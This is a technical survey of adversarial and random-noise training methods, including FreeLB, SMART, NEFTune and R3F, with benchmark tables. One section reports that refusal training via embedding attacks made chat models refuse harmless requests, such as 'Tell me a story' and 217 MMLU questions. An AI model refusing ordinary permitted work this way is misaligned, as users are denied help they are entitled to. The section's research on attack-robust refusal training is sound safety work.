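Adding clean images improved clean accuracy at every radius but never fully restored it. The improvement was somewhat smaller than the gradient-penalty theory predicts. To first order, an equal mixture halves the penalty, so it should have the same effect as halving the radius. But the mixture at 8/255 scored 84.72%, while purely adversarial training at 4/255 scored 86.54%. A training loss that curves upwards would produce a difference in this direction, because halving the radius reduces the second-order part of the penalty to a quarter, while mixing only halves it.

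TRADES is further evidence that including clean images in training is not enough to preserve clean accuracy. Its loss includes the clean images in full, yet at a radius of 8/255 its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.0%, even lower than that of PGD training.

The effect of separate statistics is clearest in residual networks, which Xie and colleagues trained with the same attack at 4/255, with and without the auxiliary layers.

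| Network | Ordinary training | Change with shared statistics | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

Here, separate statistics turned a loss of accuracy into a gain for every network. But they made almost no difference to EfficientNet-B7 on clean images. With shared statistics, B7 scored 85.1%, 0.6 points above ordinary training, and AdvProp added only 0.1 points. The auxiliary layers helped B7 more on difficult images, raising its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4.3 points.

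A possible reason is that large EfficientNets can represent both kinds of image similarly. Xie and colleagues tested this by classifying clean images with the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for the larger B7. The test also shows that the two sets of layers turn one set of weights into two different classifiers. The main classifier may be able to use weak features that help on clean images, while the auxiliary one has to avoid them, but these experiments did not measure which features each one uses.

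The radius matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, purely adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at a radius of 2/255 and by 12.6 at 8/255. But AdvProp raised B7's accuracy at 4/255, the standard radius for robustness tests on ImageNet. Earlier attempts to mix clean and adversarial images on ImageNet used a radius of 16/255 and older networks, and they always lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues credit their success with shared statistics to both the smaller radius and the better networks. Their results give more support to the networks as the reason. At 4/255, all the residual networks lost accuracy while B7 gained 0.6 points. Raising the radius to 6/255 lowered B7's accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

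FLAG uses neither a strictly clean pass nor separate batch-norm statistics, so its gains on graphs cannot depend on either. Its perturbations may be small enough that it needs neither. Kong and colleagues suggested separate statistics but did not test them.

Xie and colleagues showed that the normalisation matters, especially in residual networks. They did not test randomly perturbed images in place of adversarial ones while keeping the auxiliary layers, so it is unclear how much of AdvProp's gain depends on using gradients to choose the perturbations.

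## FreeLB and the fine-tuning of language models

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers but often raises that of language models. FLAG takes its gradient accumulation from FreeLB, a 2019 method that beat ordinary training on all eight tasks in its main comparison, with the largest gains on tasks with few training examples. However, using similar embedding perturbations to train chat models to refuse harmful requests has made them worse at ordinary ones.

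These experiments fine-tune models already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The model may have hundreds of millions of weights and the new task may have only a few thousand labelled examples, so overfitting is a serious risk.

### Why researchers perturb embeddings instead of text

Words can't be changed slightly in the way that a pixel's brightness can. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. BERT-base's table has about 30,000 rows, one for each token, so there are about 600,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token sentence. The gradient indicates only roughly which replacement increases the loss most.

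Many replacements would also change the correct label, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review. Zhu and colleagues point out that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is unclear how to find replacements that preserve the label without asking people to check them.

An ascent step can move embeddings by any amount, and a small enough move should preserve the meaning. The shifted vectors fall between the rows of the embedding table, so they correspond to no real sentence. When a word appears twice, FreeLB can shift the two occurrences in different directions, although the table has only one vector for that word.

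Zhu and colleagues describe this attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that text does not allow. That is true only if the radius is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. In one of their robustness checks, the radius was 1% of the norm of the sentence's embeddings. If word vectors have similar lengths and unrelated directions, replacing one word in twenty changes the embeddings by √(2/20), or about 32% of their norm. Training on small embedding perturbations therefore does not necessarily protect against word replacements.

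### How FreeLB differs from FLAG

Like FLAG, FreeLB starts from random noise, makes several passes and updates the weights once with the averaged gradient. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, its ascent step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \le \varepsilon}\left( \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_F} \right)$$

The Frobenius norm (subscript F) is the ℓ2 norm of all the sentence's word vectors joined together, so a single limit applies to the perturbation of the whole sentence. In a two-word sentence where the gradient has length 3 at the first word and 4 at the second, a step of α = 0.1 moves the first vector by 0.06 and the second by 0.08. FLAG's sign rule would move every entry of both vectors by the same amount.

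FreeLB also keeps PGD's projection, with a radius ε that Zhu and colleagues chose separately for each task. Their settings suggest that the projection hardly matters. The initial noise has a total length of about ε/√3. On the RTE task, they used ε = 0.15, α = 0.03 and three passes, so the noise has a length of about 0.087 and the two ascent steps that affect training add at most 0.06. The total stays below 0.15, so the projection does not change the perturbation. The same is true on four of the other seven tasks. In practice, ε mainly sets the size of the initial noise, which on RTE is longer than the two gradient steps together.

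The last difference is that FreeLB's dropout keeps the same units switched off in every pass of an update, while FLAG's code does not. Keeping the same units off raised the median score by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the three small tasks where Zhu and colleagues tested it. The same change might improve FLAG.

### Results on GLUE

Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB mainly on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks. Researchers use GLUE's development sets, which have public labels, for tuning, while the labels for its test sets are hidden on a server.

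The table shows development-set scores for RoBERTa-large, a model with 356 million weights. Each FreeLB score is the median of five runs. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) lists the scores for free training and PGD, which also come from Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Scores are accuracies, except for STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | Free training | PGD | FreeLB |
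|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
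| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with more kinds of text) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.6 |

FreeLB's largest gains were on two small tasks, from 85.61 to 88.13 on RTE and from 67.57 to 71.12 on CoLA. On the four largest tasks, it added between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Larger tasks had less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the pattern. Across the six tasks scored by accuracy, FreeLB also removed a smaller share of the errors as the training set grew: 18% on RTE, 8% on MRPC, 7% on SST-2, 5% on QNLI and QQP, and 4% on MNLI.

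The gains on MRPC and SST-2 could be due to chance, but those on CoLA and STS-B are about four times their standard error. The gain on RTE is just over twice its standard error and amounts to about seven more sentence pairs classified correctly. The published scores for ordinary RoBERTa-large, 86.6 on RTE and 68.0 on CoLA, were also higher than those from Zhu and colleagues' own runs. Using the published scores as the baseline would reduce the gains to 1.5 points on RTE and 3.1 on CoLA.

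On the hidden test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4, but the gains were less closely related to training-set size than they were for RoBERTa-large. RTE rose by 3.7 points and CoLA by 2.4, while two large tasks, QNLI and MNLI, also rose, by 1.3 and 1.1. On MRPC, the second-smallest task in the table, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%, though the fall may be chance because these are single submissions.

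FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's overall test score from 88.5 to 88.8, with gains of only 0.2 points on CoLA and 0.5 on RTE. One reason the test gains are smaller than the development gains may be that the test entry averages the predictions of seven models for each task, which reduces variance and would leave less for a regulariser to remove. Another may be that Zhu and colleagues tuned FreeLB's settings for each task on the development sets, which would inflate the gains there.

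FreeLB also improved ALBERT-xxlarge, a stronger model, and tasks with small datasets again gained more. Scores rose by 1.7 points on CoLA and 1.5 on MRPC, compared with 0.1 on MNLI. On ARC, a collection of school science questions, FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy set and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the hard set.

### Does averaging act like a larger batch?

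FreeLB ("Free Large-Batch") averages the weight gradient over K passes, each using a perturbed copy of every example in the batch. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to training on a batch K times as large. The arithmetic is correct, but a larger batch is useful because it contains more independent examples, and FreeLB's copies of an example all have the same words and label.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the copies' gradients are. Let σ² be the variance of one example's gradient, B the batch size and ρ the correlation between the gradients of two copies of the same example. The variance of the averaged gradient is then

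$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B} \cdot \frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

With B = 32 and K = 3, the variance would be that of a batch of 96 if the copies were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but that of a batch of 33 if ρ were 0.95. Zhu and colleagues did not measure ρ, but it is probably close to 1 because the perturbations are small and every copy goes through the network with the same units switched off.

Zhu and colleagues' dropout experiment is evidence against the larger-batch explanation. Switching off different units in each pass makes the copies' gradients less alike, so averaging them should remove more noise. But scores were lower on all three tasks than when every pass used the same units, at 87.14 against 88.13 on RTE, 69.31 against 71.12 on CoLA and 90.93 against 91.42 on MRPC. The test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because changing the units also makes each perturbation less suited to the next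 pass. A simpler control would be ordinary fine-tuning with a batch three times as large, which they do not report.

PGD trains only on the final perturbation, without averaging, but it still gained 1.8 points on RTE, compared with FreeLB's 2.5, and 2.1 points on CoLA, compared with FreeLB's 3.5. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on averaging. Free training, which updates the weights after every pass, did worse than PGD on six of the eight tasks and matched it on the other two.

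Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), which accumulates gradients in the same way but adds extra ascent steps. These steps take little computation because they recompute only the first part of the network and treat the gradient from the rest as constant. When the perturbation's total movement was the same for both methods, the better of two YOPO settings scored 87.05 on RTE, 70.40 on CoLA and 90.69 on MRPC, all below FreeLB. When the perturbation could move further, YOPO came within 0.1 points of FreeLB on STS-B, QNLI, QQP and MNLI. The extra steps added computation without improving accuracy.

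Another explanation for FreeLB's gains is that it makes the loss flatter around each example. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 PGD steps to search for the largest increase in loss near correctly classified development examples. The median increase was smallest for FreeLB on all three tasks they examined. But flatter models did not always score higher. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model had a median increase about 20 times that of the ordinary model, yet scored higher. On MRPC, the FreeLB and PGD models were both flatter than the ordinary one, but both scored 91.17, below its 91.67.

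### SMART: a penalty in place of perturbed training data

Jiang and colleagues' method, SMART, keeps the ordinary loss on clean text and adds a penalty for changes in the model's predictions under perturbation. This penalty is similar to that of virtual adversarial training, but SMART perturbs the embeddings. A second penalty, the proximal term, applies if the model's predictions move too far from those made with a running average of its earlier weights. This makes fine-tuning less likely to overwrite what the model learned from unlabelled text.

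SMART raised BERT-base's development accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI. With RoBERTa-large, it beat FreeLB on six of the eight tasks. The biggest difference was on RTE, where SMART scored 92.0% and FreeLB scored 88.1%, although SMART reached only 87.9% on the hidden test set.

Jiang and colleagues also removed each component in turn from the BERT-base version. The MRPC scores here are F1.

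| Training | RTE | MRPC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| Proximal term only | 70.8 | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2 | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| Both | 71.2 | 91.3 | 85.6 |

On RTE, the proximal term alone, which involves no perturbation, gave almost the whole gain. A large improvement on a small task is therefore weak evidence for adversarial perturbation in particular, since another way of restraining fine-tuning may do nearly as well. The MNLI results are better evidence, because the adversarial penalty alone added 0.9 points and the proximal term alone added only 0.3.

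### Small datasets and few trainable weights

GLUE tasks differ in kind as well as in amount of data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data size. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) varied the amount of data within each task. It studied parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small share of a model's weights. LoRA, one such method, freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, which is the product of two narrow matrices.

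Their method, SDBN, trains normally for three epochs. After that, for each batch, it takes one FGSM step on the embeddings, with a radius of 0.0001, and updates the weights using only the perturbed batch. The table shows clean accuracy for BERT-base with LoRA, first without SDBN and then with it. The tasks are to classify bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), and film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB).

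| Share of training data | Banking77 | TREC | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.56 → 91.77 | 91.44 → 92.12 | 88.30 → 88.89 |
| 20% | 82.47 → 84.81 | 81.88 → 83.24 | 86.21 → 86.56 |
| 10% | 66.42 → 72.86 | 72.20 → 74.72 | 85.46 → 86.00 |
| 5% | 36.29 → 43.30 | 56.04 → 61.76 | 84.63 → 85.22 |

The gain grew as the data shrank on Banking77 and TREC, but stayed near half a point on IMDB. IMDB has two classes, so even 5% of its reviews leaves hundreds of examples per class, whereas 5% of Banking77 leaves six or seven. The gain seems to depend on how much data the model has relative to the difficulty of the task. Across four datasets, five sizes and three ways of limiting the trainable weights, SDBN raised the average score in 56 of 60 comparisons.

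One result does not fit the idea that SDBN works by reducing overfitting. On a small subset of Banking77 with DeBERTa-v3, SDBN added 23.6 points to LoRA but only 1.3 to full fine-tuning. If SDBN worked that way, full fine-tuning should benefit most, because it trains the most weights and so has the most capacity to overfit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that restricting the weights concentrates the adversarial signal. Alternatively, LoRA training may not have finished in the 10 to 20 epochs available, and SDBN may have sped it up. Training LoRA for longer without SDBN would help to distinguish between these explanations.

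The radius also needed careful tuning. With 1,000 Banking77 messages, accuracy was 67.4% at a radius of 0.00001, 72.9% at 0.0001, 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01. The best figure, 72.9%, is also the one in the main results, so Cohen and colleagues appear to have chosen the radius using the same test data.

They also tested the models on misspelt text, which shows the limits of perturbing embeddings. Deleting the "a" from "card" makes the tokeniser split the word into two rare fragments, whose embeddings are far from the original. On BLESS, a dataset of word pairs, SDBN hardly changed accuracy on words with a missing character (60.7% to 60.8%). A version also trained on real misspellings, chosen using the gradient, reached 65.1% while keeping almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary training.

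FreeLB had mixed results on models that generate text. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned such models with LoRA on 200 examples and used FreeLB as a baseline. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, FreeLB lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 58.9% to 57.0% for a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, and from 58.0% to 53.9% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. On TweetQA, which asks about tweets, it raised the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 68.1 to 76.6. FreeLB's gains on classification tasks may therefore not carry over to text generation, although researchers who compare it with their own methods may not have tuned it fully.

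### A cheaper penalty with the same score

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used FreeLB in a logical reasoning competition. The model had to decide whether an argument was valid, however plausible its conclusion was, and in one subtask it also had to ignore irrelevant premises. The team added loss terms to stop the model from relying on plausibility, but the terms lowered accuracy on that subtask from 98.95% to 97.89%.

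Adding FreeLB and a penalty for inconsistent predictions raised accuracy to 99.47%. Shaikh and colleagues then tried a different consistency penalty without FreeLB, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for a simple and a complicated wording of the same argument. This is close to SMART's penalty, but uses a real rewording instead of a perturbed embedding. It gave the same accuracy and the same overall score of 57.53. FreeLB needs several passes for each update, so they dropped it when they moved to a larger model, which achieved a perfect score with the second penalty.

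This is a sensible engineering choice but weak evidence about the two methods. The accuracies differ by multiples of about 0.53 points, which implies around 190 test arguments. Ordinary training therefore made two errors, and the systems with FreeLB and with the penalty that takes less compute made one each. The penalty also needs two wordings of every argument, which the team could generate by rule but most datasets don't have.

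### Training chat models to refuse

Developers also use embedding perturbations to make chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests to make a harmful answer more likely and trains the model to refuse anyway. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, CAT also trains it on seven times as many unperturbed ordinary conversations.

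The models became much harder to attack, but most lost some ability. The table shows scores before and after CAT. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
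| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

Exam scores can hide much of this damage because researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and a model may refuse far more often when the formatting is included. An earlier model, trained on altered text instead of embeddings, scored 61.7 on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues gave their models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format. The CAT-trained Zephyr-7B refused 217, while the original Zephyr-7B refused none.

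Larger losses appear when a language model compares whole answers. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six chat models. They measured how often another language model judged each model's answers better than those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. They also tested a variant of CAT that penalises uneven singular values in the embedding table, which measure how strongly the table stretches different directions.

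| Model | Original | CAT | CAT with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Every model got worse, and Mistral-7B lost 75 points. The added penalty reversed much of the drop for Vicuna but made Llama-3.1 worse still. Its effect is hard to isolate, because Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in the variant and 0.5 in plain CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that puts more weight on the harder adversarial examples, and reports a reduction in ordinary ability comparable to that of earlier methods.

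These losses do not contradict FreeLB's gains. FreeLB perturbs examples of the target task and keeps their correct labels, whereas CAT perturbs a separate set of requests and trains the model to refuse them, and these refusals can spread to harmless requests. A shortage of clean data is not the obvious cause of the losses, since most of CAT's training examples are clean.

Xhonneux and colleagues partly tested whether the perturbation causes the harm, using CAPO, a related method that trains without ordinary conversations. For Gemma-2B, CAPO without perturbation left the MMLU score almost unchanged (down 0.1 points) and raised accuracy on the easy ARC questions by 9.4 points. With perturbation, the two scores fell by 1.4 and 2.6 points. For Phi-3-mini, however, MMLU fell by 4.1 points without perturbation and only 2.2 with it. The perturbation was therefore harmful in Gemma-2B, but most of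 the damage in Phi-3-mini seems to come from the refusal training.

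## Random noise in place of gradients: NEFTune and related tests

Random noise sometimes regularises a model as effectively as a perturbation that follows the gradient, and it needs no ascent steps. In an early test on film reviews, gradient-based perturbations clearly did better. Later teams fine-tuned language models with random noise and reported scores that matched or beat those of FreeLB and SMART. None of these comparisons kept all other conditions equal, so how much the perturbation's direction matters is still uncertain.

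### What a fair comparison needs

Size is the hardest thing to equalise. The noise can have the same norm as the adversarial perturbation, or be large enough to raise the loss by the same amount. These two sizes are very different. In the linear example earlier, noise had to be 79 times as wide to have the same effect.

A gradient perturbation should outperform random noise of the same norm simply because it raises the loss more. If the two are matched by rise in loss instead, any remaining difference must come from their direction, but noise large enough to match the gradient's effect may change what the input means. Someone choosing between the methods mainly wants to know how each performs at its own best size. Researchers can make all three comparisons by training at a range of sizes and reporting the norm and the rise in loss for each.

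The two methods should also use the same amount of compute. FLAG takes three passes per update, so the noise method should get three noisy passes per update or three times as many epochs. A third run, with the same number of passes but no perturbation, would isolate the effect of the extra passes.

Finally, a fair comparison requires tuning both methods equally, on data kept apart from the final test, and summarising their repeated runs in the same way. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so comparing one method's best run with another's median can make equally good methods look different.

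### An early control experiment

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) come closest to these standards. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They perturbed the word embeddings along the gradient, then repeated the training with Gaussian noise of a fixed length instead.

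| Added to the clean loss | Test error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.39% |
| Loss under random noise | 7.20% |
| Loss under adversarial perturbation | 6.21% |

Compared with the baseline, the model classified about 48 more of the 25,000 test reviews correctly with random noise and about 295 more with the adversarial perturbation. Noise therefore gave about a sixth of the adversarial perturbation's improvement.

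Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed variance, so the network could not shrink the effect of a perturbation by making its word vectors longer. They tuned the dropout rate and the radius on validation data, but do not make clear whether the random noise used a separate radius. If it used the adversarial radius, the test compared perturbations of equal norm, and random noise should do badly in that comparison. The adversarial method also used more computation, since it needed an extra pass to find the gradient.

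Miyato and colleagues used a similar design in the earlier comparison on images. They kept the penalty from virtual adversarial training and left out only the search for the most damaging direction, using random perturbation instead. This gave about half of virtual adversarial training's improvement.

### How NEFTune works

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, used noise alone to fine-tune language models on instructions paired with good answers. For each training example, NEFTune draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry of every token's embedding, scales these numbers and adds them to the embeddings:

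$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}} \, u, \qquad u_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

Here L is the number of tokens, d is the embedding dimension and α sets the strength of the noise. The rest of training is unchanged, with one pass per update, and the trained model runs without noise.

The scaling keeps the total length of the noise at about α/√3 however long the text is. With α = 5 and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each entry moves by up to 0.0078 in a 100-token text and up to 0.0039 in a 400-token text, but the total length is about 2.9 in both. Jain and colleagues credit the rule to FreeLB and FLAG. The rule matches FreeLB's starting noise, with α in place of ε, so NEFTune amounts to FreeLB's first pass without the ascent steps. FLAG's starting noise instead has the same limit for every feature, regardless of graph size.

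### Better chat scores, unchanged knowledge

Jain and colleagues measured chat quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The table shows win rates for LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on four datasets, without and with NEFTune.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate | Average answer, characters |
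|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% → 64.7% | 375 → 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% → 79.6% | 864 → 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% → 76.3% | 1,011 → 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% → 70.6% | 1,101 → 1,694 |

The size of the gain depends on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the outputs instead of GPT-4, the win rate on Alpaca rose by 14 points rather than 35, and on Evol-Instruct by 5 rather than 9. Jain and colleagues also used the AlpacaEval score itself to choose α from three values, and used the same random seed for every run. The choice of α cannot explain much of the gain on Alpaca, though, because all three values gave ChatGPT win rates between 61% and 63%, compared with 48% without noise.

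Scores hardly changed on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. NEFTune therefore seems to have changed how the models wrote their answers more than it changed their knowledge.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops a model from copying the style and wording of its fine-tuning data. With NEFTune, the model had a higher loss on its training examples and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, as expected of a regulariser. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer word sequences with the reference answers. But on Alpaca, with ChatGPT as judge, NEFTune's advantage shrank from 14.6 points after one epoch to 10.7 after nine, whereas it should have grown with longer training if less overfitting were the whole explanation.

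### Did the judge reward longer answers?

NEFTune made answers longer on every dataset, and almost three times as long on Alpaca, where the win rate rose most. People and language models tend to prefer longer answers, so the win rate may have risen because the answers were longer. Jain and colleagues tested this by getting longer answers from a LLaMA-1 model fine-tuned on Alpaca without NEFTune.

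| Model | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary, forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,110 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

The NEFTune paper concludes that length alone cannot explain the gain. Its results from forcing the model to keep writing support this, but they are weak evidence, because a model that has to continue after it has finished will often add padding. Asking for a longer answer recovered about half the gain, even though those answers were much shorter than NEFTune's. A better test would use a prompt that produced answers as long as NEFTune's, about 1,060 characters, or a win rate corrected for length.

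Other results suggest that extra length stops helping once answers are long. With Gaussian noise, LLaMA-2's answers on Alpaca were longer (1,371 characters) than with uniform noise, but their ChatGPT win rate was slightly lower.

Jain and colleagues also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 pairs and the ordinary model's in 30, with 22 ties, which is a win rate of 74.6% by AlpacaEval's formula. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, NEFTune's win rate was 92.8%, so GPT-4's ratings may overstate its lead. The human ratings don't settle whether NEFTune's answers were preferred for their length either, since the raters had invented the method and could see which answers were longer.

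### NEFTune against adversarial fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues compared NEFTune with FreeLB on LLaMA-1-7B, fine-tuned on Evol-Instruct. The ChatGPT win rate was 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. They tuned FreeLB but do not report how many settings they tried or how large its perturbations were. NEFTune's 4-point lead over FreeLB is about 1.7 times its standard error if we treat the two win rates as independent. They give no answer lengths for FreeLB, so the lead could partly reflect longer answers.

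Cohen and colleagues included NEFTune in their 2026 experiments with small training sets. They tested on SQuAD (scored by exact match), TweetQA (F1) and BLESS (accuracy). These tasks have definite correct answers, so a longer answer earns no extra credit. SDBN is their own single-step adversarial method.

| Task and model | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SDBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | – |
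| SQuAD, Qwen, 7 billion | 58.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | – |
| TweetQA, LLaMA, 7 billion | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | – |
| SQuAD, DeBERTa-v3 | 55.0 | 55.0 | – | 57.8 |
| BLESS, DeBERTa-v3 | 89.8 | 89.1 | – | 89.8 |

NEFTune gained at most 1.3 points in these tests, far less than on AlpacaEval. It beat FreeLB in both SQuAD comparisons but lost to it by 7 points on TweetQA, so neither random noise nor gradient-based perturbation was consistently better.

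The tuning may have favoured SDBN. Cohen and colleagues describe a search over SDBN's radius but none over NEFTune's α. SDBN also used more computation. With LoRA, it took 163 milliseconds per batch, compared with 116 for ordinary training, while drawing random noise takes almost no time.

The two methods also use perturbations of very different sizes. With α = 5, the smallest value in Jain and colleagues' main experiments, NEFTune would change the embedding entries of a 15-token message in BERT-base by up to 0.047, more than 400 times SDBN's 0.0001. Gradient steps much smaller than 0.047 ruined training on Banking77, so a comparison at equal norm would need either noise too weak to matter or a gradient step far too strong.

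Noise levels can be hard to compare even between papers that use NEFTune. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds uniform noise of "magnitude 0.1" when training a model to find names, dates and sums of money in financial text. If 0.1 is the limit on each entry of the noise, it corresponds to α = 45 for a 50-token sentence, three times the largest value Jain and colleagues used. If 0.1 is α itself, the noise is 50 times weaker than at their smallest α.

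### R3F: a consistency penalty with random noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the gradient from SMART. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the model's predictions but draws the perturbation z at random:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \; + \; \lambda \, \big( D[\,p(x), p(x+z)\,] + D[\,p(x+z), p(x)\,] \big)$$

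Here p(x) is the model's predicted probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken in both directions. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, each update takes the time of three forward passes in ordinary training, four in R3F, and at least six in SMART and FreeLB.

The table shows scores for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets. The ordinary runs use longer training and a corrected optimiser.

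| Task | Ordinary, improved | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

On these tasks, R3F was about as good as the adversarial methods. On RTE, however, its 88.5% was well below SMART's published 92.0%.

The comparison with FreeLB is biased towards R3F, because the R3F scores are the best of ten runs while FreeLB's are medians of five. On CoLA, R3F's median was 70.6, slightly below FreeLB's 71.1. The comparison with SMART is fairer, because Aghajanyan and colleagues ran SMART themselves on three tasks, with the same search budget and ten seeds for each method. R3F had the higher median and the higher best score. It also used less computation, so extra compute cannot explain its lead.

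But the noise may not explain why R3F works. Its standard deviation was only 0.00001 per entry. For a 50-token sentence in RoBERTa-large, the whole noise vector would have a length of about 0.002, roughly a fortieth of FreeLB's starting noise on RTE. The model also used dropout, and if the two passes switched off different units, dropout probably changed the predictions far more than the noise did. R3F would then mainly train the model to make the same prediction under different dropout patterns. A run with the penalty but no noise would test this, but Aghajanyan and colleagues do not report one.

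### Noisy Nodes: noise with something to predict

On molecules, noise helped much more when the network also had to remove it. In *Simple GNN Regularisation for 3D Molecular Property Prediction & Beyond*, Godwin, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2021) add random noise to the positions of a molecule's atoms and train the network to predict both the molecule's property and each atom's original position. They call this method Noisy Nodes.

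Godwin and colleagues added the second task because nodes' states tend to become alike in deep graph networks. The network has to predict a separate correction for each atom, so it must keep their states distinct up to the last layer.

Godwin and colleagues separated the noise from the second task on QM9, a collection of 134,000 small molecules with 12 properties to predict.

| Training | Average standardised error | Change |
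|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.17 | – |
| Noise only | 1.16 | −0.9% |
| Noise and position prediction | 0.90 | −23.1% |

Noise alone did almost nothing, so the second task was essential. On a dataset of catalysts, predicting positions improved the network even without added noise, and adding noise improved it further.

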